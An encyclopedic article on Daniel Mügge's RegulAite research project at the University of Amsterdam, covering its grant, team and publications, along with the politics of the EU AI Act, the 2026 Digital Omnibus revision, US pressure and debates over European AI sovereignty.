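# RegulAite: Daniel Mügge's research project on the politics and geopolitics of EU AI regulation

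## RegulAite's funding, research questions, team and public events

RegulAite is a research project at the University of Amsterdam. It studies how the European Union (EU) makes rules for artificial intelligence (AI), and how competition with the United States and China shapes those rules. The political economist Daniel Mügge leads it with a personal grant of €1.5 million from the Dutch Research Council (NWO). According to its official entry in the university's *Political Economy and Transnational Governance*, the project runs from 1 September 2022 to 31 August 2027. Its stated aim is to work out how the EU can still have effective rules that serve public objectives in a field that the United States and China dominate.

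### The AI Act

Much of the project concerns the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses and for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Legislators were still working on it when ChatGPT took off, and *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* describes the ensuing debate over whether general-purpose systems needed their own rules. Legislators added such rules and reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, according to *Panel discussion* (2024), a notice from the Dutch research consortium AlgoSoc. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted the Act on 21 May 2024. It entered into force that August, and the duties for general-purpose models followed a year later. A European AI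 Office and national authorities share enforcement. The Netherlands published a draft of its own implementing law only on 20 April 2026, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff explains in *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*. By then the Commission had already proposed revising the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package from November 2025 that delays and simplifies parts of the AI Act and other digital laws. A contributor to the Commission's Apply AI Alliance forum dates the Council's final approval of the package to June 2026.

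In the University of Amsterdam's March 2025 interview *Europe's digital dilemma* (2025), Mügge said that the Act bans some uses of AI, such as systems built to manipulate people. He said it also tries to prevent discrimination by algorithms, for example in hiring, and seeks to hold powerful models accountable for the problems they cause, including harmful content. Mügge objected that these measures mostly protect individual rights. In his view, the Act does too little about AI's effects on society as a whole, such as its role in spreading misinformation, and gives the public no way to steer digitalisation in a direction that is good for everyone.

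### The grant

The University of Amsterdam (2022) announced the award on 15 March 2022 under the project's formal title, "Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in the Shadow of Global Interdependence". The award is a Vici, a personal grant from NWO's Talent Scheme that lets an established researcher build a group over five years. Candidates must already have shown that they can develop an innovative line of research and coach younger colleagues.

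Mügge received €1.5 million, according to the university. Leiden University's *Vici grants for three Leiden researchers* (2022) gives that amount as the maximum for a Vici grant. In March, NWO announced grants for 22 researchers from the exact sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, having named 12 winners in applied science and health research in February. That made 34 grants from 306 applications, or about one in nine, according to *UU researchers score six Vici grants*, a report by Utrecht University's news site DUB that appears to cover the same round.

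### What the project set out to do

According to the university's announcement, RegulAite addresses the problem that the effectiveness of EU AI rules depends heavily on what happens in the United States, in China, and in the international forums that set technical standards. Mügge uses the term "regulatory interdependence" for the way the content and effect of one jurisdiction's rules depend on what other jurisdictions and global standard-setters do. He promised NWO that the project would compare different kinds of "AI diplomacy", meaning how the EU deals with other powers over AI rules, and assess which of them would make EU rules more effective.

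In a University of Amsterdam interview in May 2022, four months before the project started, Mügge said the group would first map how far effective EU regulation currently depended on the actions of others. It would then use the results to outline future scenarios and give the advantages and disadvantages of specific choices. According to the earlier announcement, the scenarios were meant to support Europe's attempts to protect its "digital sovereignty".

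RegulAite started from the assumption, which Mügge stated in the interview, that the EU should not take the same approach to all AI systems. For some applications, he said, it might do best to follow the American approach, for others to seek a global agreement, and for others to develop its own rules. In November 2021, before the award, Mügge had already argued in *Cooperation à la carte is the way forward for EU AI regulation* (Mügge, 2021) that a single set of global or even transatlantic rules might be wrong for an EU with such high ethical ambitions. The project still had to answer the harder question of which approach fits which application, and why.

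An example in the interview shows why the answer might differ from case to case. Suppose a Chinese company offers a promising system for detecting cancer early. Before using it, a European hospital would want to know whether the developers had collected their data ethically. To find out, the EU needs some kind of agreement with China, which Europeans often cite as the model of how not to use AI. Talks with the United States on ethical frameworks were already under way in 2022, and Mügge called their prospects open to debate.

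He also pointed to complications inside Europe. Germany is traditionally cautious about privacy and favours stricter rules, while Estonia sees itself as a digital laboratory and has more to gain from looser ones. Brussels wanted a strong European AI industry too, partly because European companies are easier to regulate. The large technology companies lobby against restrictive rules, but Brussels needs their technical knowledge to write rules that work. Mügge thought it questionable that these companies would, in effect, help decide which systems may enter the European market.

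In the March 2025 interview, Mügge said that Donald Trump's election victory had surprised many people in Brussels, and that the new US government was taking digital technology in a different direction from the one Europe had expected. Following the American approach had been a plausible option in 2022, but by the time of the interview that approach had changed.

### Mügge's earlier work

Mügge researched finance and economic statistics before he turned to AI. His 2008 doctoral thesis, *Widen the Market, Narrow the Competition*, is about how the governance of EU capital markets moved to the European level. It won the European Consortium for Political Research's prize for the best dissertation in political science. He later edited a book on Europe's role in global financial regulation after the 2007 crisis, and was lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy* until 2016.

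Mügge has held the chair in Political Arithmetic since 1 September 2016. The name dates from the seventeenth century, when the Englishman William Petty invented "Political Arithmetick", a forerunner of today's impact assessments and evidence-based policy. The University of Amsterdam's *Daniel Mügge professor of Political Arithmetic* (2016) describes the chair's subject as the use of numbers such as gross domestic product and price indexes to steer an economy, and the political decisions behind the formulas.

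Before RegulAite, Mügge led FickleFormulas, a project that studied the political origins of the formulas behind macroeconomic indicators. The European Research Council and NWO funded it, according to the University of Sheffield's page *Professor Daniel Mügge*. NWO's share was a Vidi grant, so the 2022 Vici was Mügge's second personal grant from the same scheme.

Mügge also co-founded the university's AI & Politics research platform and the research priority area of the same name, according to Tech Policy Press' *Daniel Mügge*. The Faculty of Social and Behavioural Sciences funds the priority area with €250,000 a year for five years. Its guiding question, according to the University of Amsterdam's *AI & Politics*, is how AI and politics affect each other. The priority area funded ten research projects in 2025 and supports four postdoctoral researchers. One of them, Lisa Fenner, studies how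 civil society organisations take part in making EU policy on AI, a topic close to RegulAite's, but the post is part of the priority area, not the Vici project.

### The team and its collaborators

Two researchers besides Mügge are documented members of RegulAite. Orla Hennessy began a PhD in 2023, and the University of Amsterdam's page *O.E. (Orla) Hennessy* lists RegulAite as her current project. She works on technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies can follow to show that a product meets a requirement. She asks how much the EU can influence AI standards, what part third parties play in the process, and how the standards affect businesses, policymakers and society. Her work seems the closest in RegulAite to FickleFormulas, since it too concerns technical documents with political consequences.

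Nora von Ingersleben-Seip has been a postdoctoral researcher on the project. She previously ran the Thai branch of an AI start-up. According to The Conversation's *Nora von Ingersleben-Seip*, her main question is how and when the EU should work with China on designing and enforcing AI rules. Her work and Hennessy's together cover China and the standard-setting forums, two of the three outside influences in the grant announcement.

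The third, the United States, is closest to the work of Leevi Saari, a PhD candidate in the same programme group as Mügge. Saari studies the ideas, networks and tools of transatlantic AI governance, according to his profile at the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank in Brussels. He is better described as a close colleague than as a documented member of RegulAite. As a policy adviser in the European Parliament, he worked on the AI Act and three other major digital laws, according to the AI Now Institute, a research institute where he is now EU Policy Fellow. He co-wrote the institute's October 2024 report on industrial policy for AI. The day it came out, he also published an essay in Finnish, *Tekoälyhaaveista tekoälyrealismiin* (2024), which warned that an ill-considered rush into AI could make Europe more dependent. His most recent piece for FEPS, "The AI bubble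 is already here", dates from May 2026.

Other collaborators have co-written work with Mügge or written on the same themes. Regine Paul, a professor of political science at the University of Bergen in Norway, wrote the book *The AI Matrix* (2025) with Mügge and Vali Stan. Stan was a research assistant in political economy at the University of Amsterdam and later became a research fellow on "AI for whom and for what?", a project of the think tank Common Wealth and University College London, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vali Stan*. Natan Amado wrote a working paper on AI sovereignty, the ambition to decide for oneself how AI is built and used.

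### Main publications

The main writings, in order of date, are these:

- November 2021: Mügge's essay on cooperation "à la carte", which came before the grant.
- 2022: *Regulatory Interdependence in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Mügge on the site of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation.
- 2024: *Regulatory interdependence in AI* (2024), a 12-page chapter in the *Handbook on Public Policy and Artificial Intelligence*.
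- 2024: Mügge's article on the EU's AI sovereignty.
- 16 December 2025: *The AI Matrix: Profits, Power, Politics*, a book of 176 pages from Agenda Publishing.

The book was partly produced outside the Vici group. Paul, one of its three authors, works in Norway, and she acknowledges in the University of Bergen's *New book unpacks the global politics of AI tech transformation* that her university's library fund paid for open access. The book is also the most public-facing of these works, written for readers both inside and outside universities.

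### Public events

On 26 January 2024, SPUI25, a venue for academic debates in Amsterdam, held an evening on the governance of AI after the AI Act deal. Negotiators had reached that political deal seven weeks earlier, and the governments' final vote was four months away.

A second Amsterdam evening, at the cultural centre Pakhuis de Zwijger, was about *The AI Matrix*. It began with who benefits from AI, then turned to digital sovereignty, which both the EU and the Dutch government had taken up as a goal. The questions were how ambitious those plans are, whether existing policy gives them a real chance, and whether the resulting technology would benefit the whole of society.

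Mügge's three fellow speakers came from outside political economy. Corinne Cath is an anthropologist of the computing industry and interim director of digital work at ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation. The job includes countering the power of large technology companies over infrastructure such as cloud computing and undersea cables. Felienne Hermans is a professor of computer science education at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and teaches at a secondary school one day a week. She created Hedy, a programming language for beginners that works in many human languages. Femke Snelting helps to run The Institute for Technology in the Public Interest, an activist research group. She also contributes to Nubo, a small-scale alternative to the big cloud companies that offers locally hosted, open-source digital services.

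## How foreign powers shape the EU's AI rules

The idea of regulatory interdependence, that the EU's rules depend on what others do, is older than AI regulation. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, Mügge (2023) credits the term to a 2001 article by David Lazer.

In a 2022 paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Mügge described several ways one jurisdiction's approach to AI can affect others. Two jurisdictions may want the same protection but write incompatible rules, so a product made for one market does not work in the other. Or one may want stricter rules than its rivals, in which case either its own companies bear costs that foreign competitors avoid or foreign companies lose access to its market. Harm can also spread indirectly, as when surveillance tools developed under one authoritarian government help other autocrats stay in power. Economists rarely study such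 spillovers, but Mügge thinks they matter for AI because much of the worry is about values rather than trade.

### How foreign influence reaches Brussels

Foreign powers affect the EU's AI rules most directly through AI products from abroad. In his 2021 essay, Mügge asked what use EU rules against discrimination in automated CV-sorting would be if clients could simply use an American service. European authorities can test a self-driving car on a European road, but they have far more trouble finding out how a developer in another country collected its training data.

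Technical standards are another route for outside influence on the EU's AI rules. A joint committee of two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC, has worked on AI standards since 2017, and industry groups such as the Object Management Group develop formats for training data and other uses. The EU has often relied on private standard-setters, who know the technology and can update their documents faster than governments can renegotiate an agreement. But according to the Böll paper, private standards can lack effective enforcement, and companies may write them to suit themselves.

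EU officials also need the technical knowledge of the companies that lobby them. Mügge argued in 2023 that governments eventually catch up with what companies know about most technologies, but that AI companies' advantage is permanent. AI changes so fast that by the time officials understand a system, its developers have moved on to a newer one. Officials may not even know what expertise they lack, so companies could sell them technology they do not need or push for unnecessary rules.

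The word "permanent" may be too strong. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. But the commentary adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

### Follow, agree or go alone

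In the Böll paper, Mügge chooses an approach for each use of AI by asking how much foreign cooperation the EU needs to reach its goal and how much being stricter than others would cost Europe's economy. Both the need for cooperation and the cost are low for self-driving cars, because they drive on European roads and manufacturers can adapt them to local rules. The EU also needs no foreign help to forbid its banks to use AI for stock trading, but the banks would then lose ground to foreign competitors. Autonomous weapons require foreign cooperation, since European rules do little about weapons that other countries deploy.

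Mügge described a Chinese cancer-detection system in AIhub's *Researching EU regulation around AI* (2022). A European hospital could test how well the system finds tumours, but not whether the patients whose data trained it had consented. The Böll paper also gives strict consent rules for medical data as an example of a costly requirement, because they burden the developers of a product that trades freely across borders. Europe could accept the system and give up its ethical goal, or refuse it and leave patients without a promising tool. Threatening to close the market works poorly when nobody in Europe can tell whether the developer has complied. The remaining option is an agreement with China that lets outsiders check the data.

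In practice, his "AI diplomacy" consists of this sorting. Mügge prefers global standards where they match European goals. Where they don't, the EU can agree on rules with the United States or another small group, recognise foreign rules that are equally strict, or support industry standards. It can also treat closely related uses differently. For example, the EU and the United States might share a standard for algorithms that score university applications but keep separate ones for loans. Mügge thinks the EU should act alone where that best serves its goals, as it did with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law.

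Mügge developed the scheme before ChatGPT appeared. It works well for products with one purpose but less well for general-purpose models, because the same model can rank job applicants and help read medical records, and its developer cannot easily build it to follow American rules for one use and European rules for another.

All this would matter less if Europe wanted the same rules as everyone else. In the March 2025 University of Amsterdam interview, Mügge gave three reasons why it regulates more strictly:

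- It is easier to be tough on companies from other countries, and most essential digital tools in Europe are American or Chinese.
- Europe is warier of rapid technological change driven by extremely wealthy people.
- European policymakers are more willing to set limits on what people say online.

The point about foreign companies seems to conflict with his remark in 2022 that European companies are easier to regulate. Both can be true if foreign companies have fewer political allies in Europe when a law is being written, and the law is easier to enforce against European companies once it has passed. In response to those who want looser rules for the sake of growth, Mügge said that the United States accepts extreme inequality, high stress and shorter lives in exchange for its growth. But those problems have many causes, so they are weak evidence about the effects of AI rules.

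### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of European regulation concerns the EU's influence abroad. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe as foreign companies adopt them to keep access to the EU market. According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, this requires regulatory capacity, a preference for high standards and a suitable kind of product as well as a large market, and existing international institutions also matter.

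The usual evidence for the theory comes from privacy law, and the evidence from AI is thinner. The EU does have power over foreign companies inside Europe. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The next day it sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers, Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. But a company can comply in Europe without changing its product anywhere else.

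Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Axios that Americans get protections similar to the EU's through lawsuits and state laws. Meta, for example, settled with 51 attorneys general in August 2026 and agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. If Virkkunen is right, similar rules in the US and the EU are poor evidence that the EU's rules have spread.

Mügge accepts that the EU can export rules. His 2024 chapter, *Regulatory interdependence in AI*, groups the EU with the United States and China as powers that constrain everyone else, while most jurisdictions end up as rule takers. It is unclear how far the EU's market power extends in a field where Europe depends on foreign technology. The EU has also been loosening its own rules since 2025, which leaves it with less to export. MacCarthy and Propp (2025) report in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital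 Legislation* that Bradford herself said the EU was moving away from "the high water mark of regulation".

### Security and the 2023 article

A big market also counts for less once governments treat a technology as a matter of security. Mügge's 2023 article starts from the argument by political scientists Kruck and Weiss that a "regulatory security state" is emerging in Europe. States traditionally provided security with their own soldiers, agencies and budgets. Now private companies own much of the technology that security depends on, so states increasingly protect themselves by regulating companies, and power shifts from the state to the firms. The EU has relied especially heavily on rules because its member states have been reluctant to give it money or military forces.

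Mügge argues that security has also entered areas of regulation that used to be about trade or product safety. In this process, called securitisation, people come to see something as a security matter and put security above other concerns, such as rights or economic gain. The technology alone does not determine whether they should. The payments network SWIFT, for example, serves ordinary banking, but governments have also used it to punish Russia and Iran.

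Securitisation makes governments care less about whether both sides gain from a deal and more about who gains most. They share technology reluctantly, and mostly with allies. Mügge expected mixed results for the EU. Brussels is in charge of trade and product rules, so it gains influence over member states. But it can no longer offer market access in return for concessions if access depends on security concerns, and NATO gains a say in questions that the Commission used to settle largely by itself.

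Mügge saw an undecided fight over two questions about AI. The first was whether military uses matter so much that governments should regulate most AI with them in mind. The Commission had left military AI out of its proposal for the AI Act, but abilities such as navigation and object recognition have both civilian and military uses. The second was whether a transatlantic security alliance should override Europe's wish for its own approach. In the American account Mügge describes, Europe's "third way" was a delusion and Europe had to join a US-led alliance to contain China. Such an alliance would bring close cooperation across the Atlantic, less cooperation with the rest of the world, and little room for separate European rules.

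Security has since become a much higher priority in Washington. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company shut both off for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June but kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

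RUSI describes this as securitisation in a stricter sense than Mügge's, in which officials present an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle may decide it outside ordinary politics. The EU has not taken the same approach, and so far military concerns do not govern how it regulates AI in general. When it delayed parts of the AI Act in 2026, it cited late technical standards and the cost of compliance.

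In his 2023 article, Mügge expected security thinking to tie cooperation to existing alliances, but the June order shut out both allies and rivals. However, at the G7 summit that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for "trusted partners". CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, warned that Washington could grant or remove such access at will. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that technological dependence may overtake security as Washington's greatest leverage over Europe.

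### Adaptation or capitulation?

Well before that, the EU had begun to retreat from its own plans. In February 2025, *The EU AI Policy Pivot* (Mügge and Saari, 2025) listed the signs. Enforcement of the DSA had stalled, the Commission had shelved a directive on who is liable when AI systems harm people, and Virkkunen had announced that the codes of practice for AI companies would mostly "help and support" them.

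Mügge and Saari asked whether Europe was changing its rules to suit its own companies and goals (adaptation) or giving in to Donald Trump (capitulation). The two can look the same from outside, and European officials have a strong reason to deny that they are yielding, since admitting it would undermine the EU's claim to make its own rules.

Mügge and Saari saw three forces shaping EU policy. Supporters of competitiveness want deregulation and deeper markets, so that European companies can beat others on price or quality. Supporters of digital sovereignty want governments to help build European alternatives, for instance by buying European. Institutional inertia weakens both camps, because the member states deliberately gave the EU no forceful executive. Mügge and Saari attributed the end of the liability directive more to this kind of disunity than to a plan to deregulate.

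They also worried that Trump might exploit Europe's dependence on American software by forbidding security updates for Windows computers there until Brussels did as he wished. The June 2026 order proved that Washington can cut Europeans off from American AI overnight, but it was very different from the extortion they imagined. The stated reason was national security, the order covered foreigners everywhere, and Washington did not present it as a way to change EU law. Losing a new model for under three weeks is also far less disruptive than losing security updates for software that offices already use.

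*Europe's AI Strategy* (Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx, 2026) argues that Europeans worry too much about a cut-off, because American AI companies' business model depends on the European market. That dependence may restrain the companies, but this order came from the government, and Anthropic complied within a day even though it disagreed.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus is a better test of whether the EU is adapting or capitulating, because it amends the AI Act itself. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. It would mainly delay the Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices. These duties would start six or twelve months after the necessary standards became available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. The proposal would also drop companies' obligation to ensure that their staff understand AI. A companion proposal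 would make it easier to use personal data to develop AI.

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI part in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026). Negotiators failed to reach an expected deal in late April because they disagreed over product-safety laws, according to Mondaq, but reached one in May. Parliament approved the deal on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July and replaced the movable start dates with fixed ones.

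| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as employment, education and border control | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

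Parliament and the governments made parts of the package stricter. They added the new ban and gave companies less extra time for marking than the Commission had proposed. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Commission had also wanted to let companies process sensitive personal data to detect bias where "necessary", but legislators restored the stricter test of "strictly necessary". They gave way to industry on machinery, which moves largely from the AI Act to its own safety law. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which considers the original Act too demanding, calls the changes mostly cosmetic and says Brussels only gained time.

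### Did Washington cause the retreat?

Some observers think Washington was behind the Omnibus. Liberties, a civil-liberties group, points to direct American pressure and an expensive lobbying campaign by Meta, Amazon, Apple and others. Trialoog's *Digital Omnibus*, an essay on a blog of Tallinn University of Technology, argues that internal politics alone cannot explain the Commission's move. It cites Trump's threat of "substantial" tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. This evidence mostly concerns timing and motive, so it makes capitulation plausible but does not show that the Commission acted because of the threats.

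MacCarthy and Propp point out that the Omnibus left alone the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets competition rules for the largest platforms. These were the laws the Trump administration was most likely to target, so if Brussels was trying to placate Trump, it loosened the wrong ones. In the same week as the Omnibus, the Commission opened investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft, and on 5 December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million.

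There is also plenty of evidence for domestic causes. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned in a report for the EU that Europe was failing to build an innovative technology economy. The AI changes belong to a series of ten simplification packages that the Commission has proposed since February 2025, after a call from EU leaders. According to a Council announcement in *Artificial Intelligence*, on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the other packages cover subjects such as farming and chemicals, which have little to do with Silicon Valley.

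The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities. These reasons deserve some suspicion, since officials would hardly have cited American threats in a law, but they are easy to check. The Netherlands, for instance, published its draft implementing law less than four months before the high-risk duties were due to start. Mügge identifies standard-setting as one route for foreign influence, but the regulation does not attribute the delay to foreigners.

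On balance, adaptation describes the Omnibus better than capitulation. The competitiveness camp got the delay it wanted, but much of the justification came from inertia, because the EU had not finished the preparations its own law required. Lobbying makes this harder to judge, since American companies also gain from later deadlines. MacCarthy and Propp doubt that the delay will help European companies, and suspect that fragmented markets and underdeveloped capital markets hold them back more than digital rules do.

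Mügge and Saari had proposed a different test, which was whether Europe would back down once the White House tried to penalise governments that tax or fine American technology companies. So far it has mostly not done so. In late June 2026, a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened 100% tariffs on any country with a digital services tax, but the EU did not back down (Alina Maria Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). In July, American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That month, a leading member of the European Parliament predicted more American action after an EU fine on Google (Euronews, 2026, *'Expect more action from the US after the Google fine,' Top MEP*).

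On 1 September the US government launched its "Carolina Principles", which urge the G20 countries not to create new AI rules or regulators. But sixteen days later the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would impose child-safety duties on online services, including chatbots and AI companions. According to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026), adoption is not expected before 2028.

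In October, the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The Commission passed the message on to the member states and declined to comment.

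## What the EU wants AI sovereignty for

American pressure of this kind makes independence attractive but leaves open what Europe should use it for. Mügge took up that question in *EU AI sovereignty for whom, to what end, and to whose benefit?* (2024), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. By then, the Commission had wanted AI sovereignty for years.

Mügge starts from the premise that the EU's ambition for AI sovereignty attracts support because it is vague. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, he writes that "AI made in Europe" can rally people who want different things. A start-up founder can take it as a promise of subsidies, and a privacy campaigner as a promise of protection from large technology companies. These differences become a problem when somebody has to write a budget or a law.

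The term has since become more popular but no clearer. In July 2026 the economist Cristina Caffarra complained of "sovereignty overload", in which everyone attaches a favourite cause to the word (Caffarra, 2026, *The ‘Sovereignty’ Narratives That Don’t Help Europe*). Moës, Lorente and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beware of Geeks Bearing Gifts* that true sovereignty has to include frontier AI, the most advanced models. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI more quickly*).

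### Three trade-offs

Mügge's first trade-off is about who gains power over whom. Under "jurisdictional sovereignty", European authorities and technology companies in Europe work together against the United States and China. Requiring government offices to buy European cloud services would serve this aim. Under "citizen sovereignty", people gain control over technology, including against companies based in Europe. An example would be a right for workers to contest an algorithm's decision, whoever sold the software.

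At the moment the two often coincide, because the largest companies are American. Fining X, for example, can both assert the EU's authority and protect users. They diverge when the company is European, as when a European developer asks for looser privacy rules to catch up with foreign rivals.

The second trade-off is between winning an AI race and leaving it. If future prosperity depends on AI and the winner takes nearly everything, it makes sense to spend large sums of public money on computing centres and bring AI into as many workplaces as possible. But Mügge points out that someone might instead think the main threats to society are economic dynamics that create inequality, make jobs duller and damage the environment. For that person, sovereignty would mean the freedom to stop competing. A government could reject a use of AI that raises output but makes work worse, even if other countries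 adopt it.

The third is between benefiting Europeans and taking responsibility for people elsewhere. Europe could recruit AI specialists from poorer countries to strengthen its own industry, or hold back to avoid draining them of talent. It could also restrict the outsourcing of the most degrading work in the AI supply chain and take account of environmental damage abroad. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *The EU AI Act and environmental protection* (2024) gives an example from Chile, where Google planned a data centre in Cerrillos that would have used about 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day in a region with severe droughts. Local activists got a court to suspend construction.

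People elsewhere may also want AI sovereignty. Natan Amado's 2025 working paper applies the idea to Latin America. Chile launched Latam-GPT, a model meant to give the region its own AI, on 10 February 2026 (Levy Daniel, 2026, *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?*). Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* lists several obstacles, including the loss of the region's best AI researchers to better-paid jobs in richer countries. If Europe recruits these researchers to reduce its dependence on the United States, it makes Latin America's attempt harder.

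### What the EU's documents show

To see which side the EU had chosen, Mügge compared the three trade-offs with the Commission's AI strategy since 2018 and with the negotiations over the AI Act. The strategy documents include the 2018 Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, the 2020 White Paper on AI and the 2021 update of the plan. He reached three findings:

- The EU puts jurisdictional independence ahead of citizen sovereignty. The Commission envisaged public authorities and European companies joining forces, and hardly criticised the commercial motives behind AI.
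- It embraces the race. In the White Paper, the Commission wrote that "the race for global leadership" was "ongoing", and it wanted Europe to adopt AI faster to make up lost ground.
- It largely neglects people outside the EU. The Commission acknowledged that AI uses electricity and raw materials, but showed little appetite for slowing or redirecting digitalisation to limit the harm.

The AI Act negotiations suggest the same. The Commission's draft left AI's environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct. Parliament wanted high-risk systems to be able to record their energy consumption, and wanted providers to assess each system's environmental effects over its whole life. Under its proposals, developers of foundation models, the large models that many applications share, would have had to follow standards for reducing energy and resource use. Parliament also added foreseeable environmental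 harm to the assessments of how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights.

Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then removed most of this, according to Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. The final Act tells the Commission to request standards on resource use, but companies mostly don't have to follow them. Developers of general-purpose models must disclose known or estimated energy consumption, but not water and mineral use or electronic waste. Warso and Shrishak (2024) chose the title *Hope* to describe what they saw as the Act's position on environmental harm. Parliament's amendments had also mentioned help for people who lose out economically from digitalisation. Little of that survived, and Mügge found that what remained lacked "concreteness and teeth".

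The negotiations are better evidence of the EU's aims than the strategy papers, which take little effort to write, because in the negotiations Parliament gave up things it had voted for. The negotiations also support Mügge's argument that the EU's course was a political choice and did not simply follow from the technology, since a majority in Parliament had voted for something different.

Neither kind of document shows why officials and negotiators made the choices they did. Commission officials may believe in the race, or they may have found that talk of a race persuades finance ministers. Negotiators may have dropped the energy rules to protect industry, or because they thought such rules belonged in environmental law. Interviews and internal records would be better evidence of motive.

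AI documents also cover only part of EU digital policy. The GDPR, the DSA and the DMA give people some protection from large companies, so EU digital policy as a whole may do more for citizen sovereignty than its AI strategy does. The documents also provide little evidence of the strategy's effects. The Commission had talked about a race for years, yet Europe still imports more than 80% of its digital services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026). Mügge's claim that the EU's approach feeds geo-economic tensions would also need evidence of how other governments responded to that approach.

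### Foreign where possible, European where necessary

Mügge has since proposed that Europe use digital technology for social progress, buy from foreign suppliers where possible, and build a "Eurostack" where necessary. He has also suggested that losing the AI race could be a blessing. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI is about politics* (2026), an interview about *The AI Matrix*, he objected to treating AI as a meteor that has hit the planet and that people must now live with. He said societies should use AI when it makes everyone better off and otherwise reject it.

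The name Eurostack comes from a larger plan for European digital technology. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack* puts the plan's cost at around €300 billion by 2035, starting with a €10 billion technology fund. Governments and businesses would buy European products first, possibly under a "Buy European Act". The sum is less daunting than it looks, because the EU spends €264 billion a year on IT products and services, most of them American. But a state that buys European first still has to pay for the services, which may be worse or more expensive.

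The "Europe first" version of EuroStack is mostly about jurisdictional sovereignty. In *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, Bria (2026) wants to combine the plan with cooperation with poorer countries and to treat AI, data and computing power as global public goods. That version would also address the third trade-off. People can therefore support EuroStack for conflicting reasons, as they can AI sovereignty.

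Mügge's own formula is more modest because it treats European production as the exception. It resembles his earlier advice to choose a different form of cooperation for each use of AI. Deciding what counts as necessary is the hard part. A foreign payroll program is easier to replace than the software that runs a power grid, but much depends on how quickly a supplier could withdraw its product and whether a substitute exists.

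### Can Europe afford to lose the race?

AI has become far more capable since Mügge's article appeared in 2024, so falling behind now does more harm. In September 2026 a group including the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager said Europe had one year to act. They want it to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year…*. "Europe 2031", a scenario by a group of AI researchers, argues that Europe risks economic and political irrelevance if it cannot compete at the frontier. The scenario predicted that the United States would restrict foreign access to an advanced model in 2029, according to Tech Policy Press (2026). The United States did so within days of the scenario's publication, with the June order against Anthropic.

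Mügge replies that the race is based on two assumptions, that prosperity depends on AI and that the winner takes all. AI progress through 2026 has made the first much more plausible but has done less to support the second, because a country can benefit from a technology it did not invent if it can buy or copy it.

This is a good reply to those who think Europe must win the AI race, but it works less well against those who only want Europe to stay close enough to the frontier that nobody can shut it out. Refusing a harmful use of AI also differs from lacking a useful one. If Europe has no access to the best systems for medicine or cyber defence, it can't choose whether to use them. So losing the race could be a blessing only if Europeans can still get the AI they want from somebody else.

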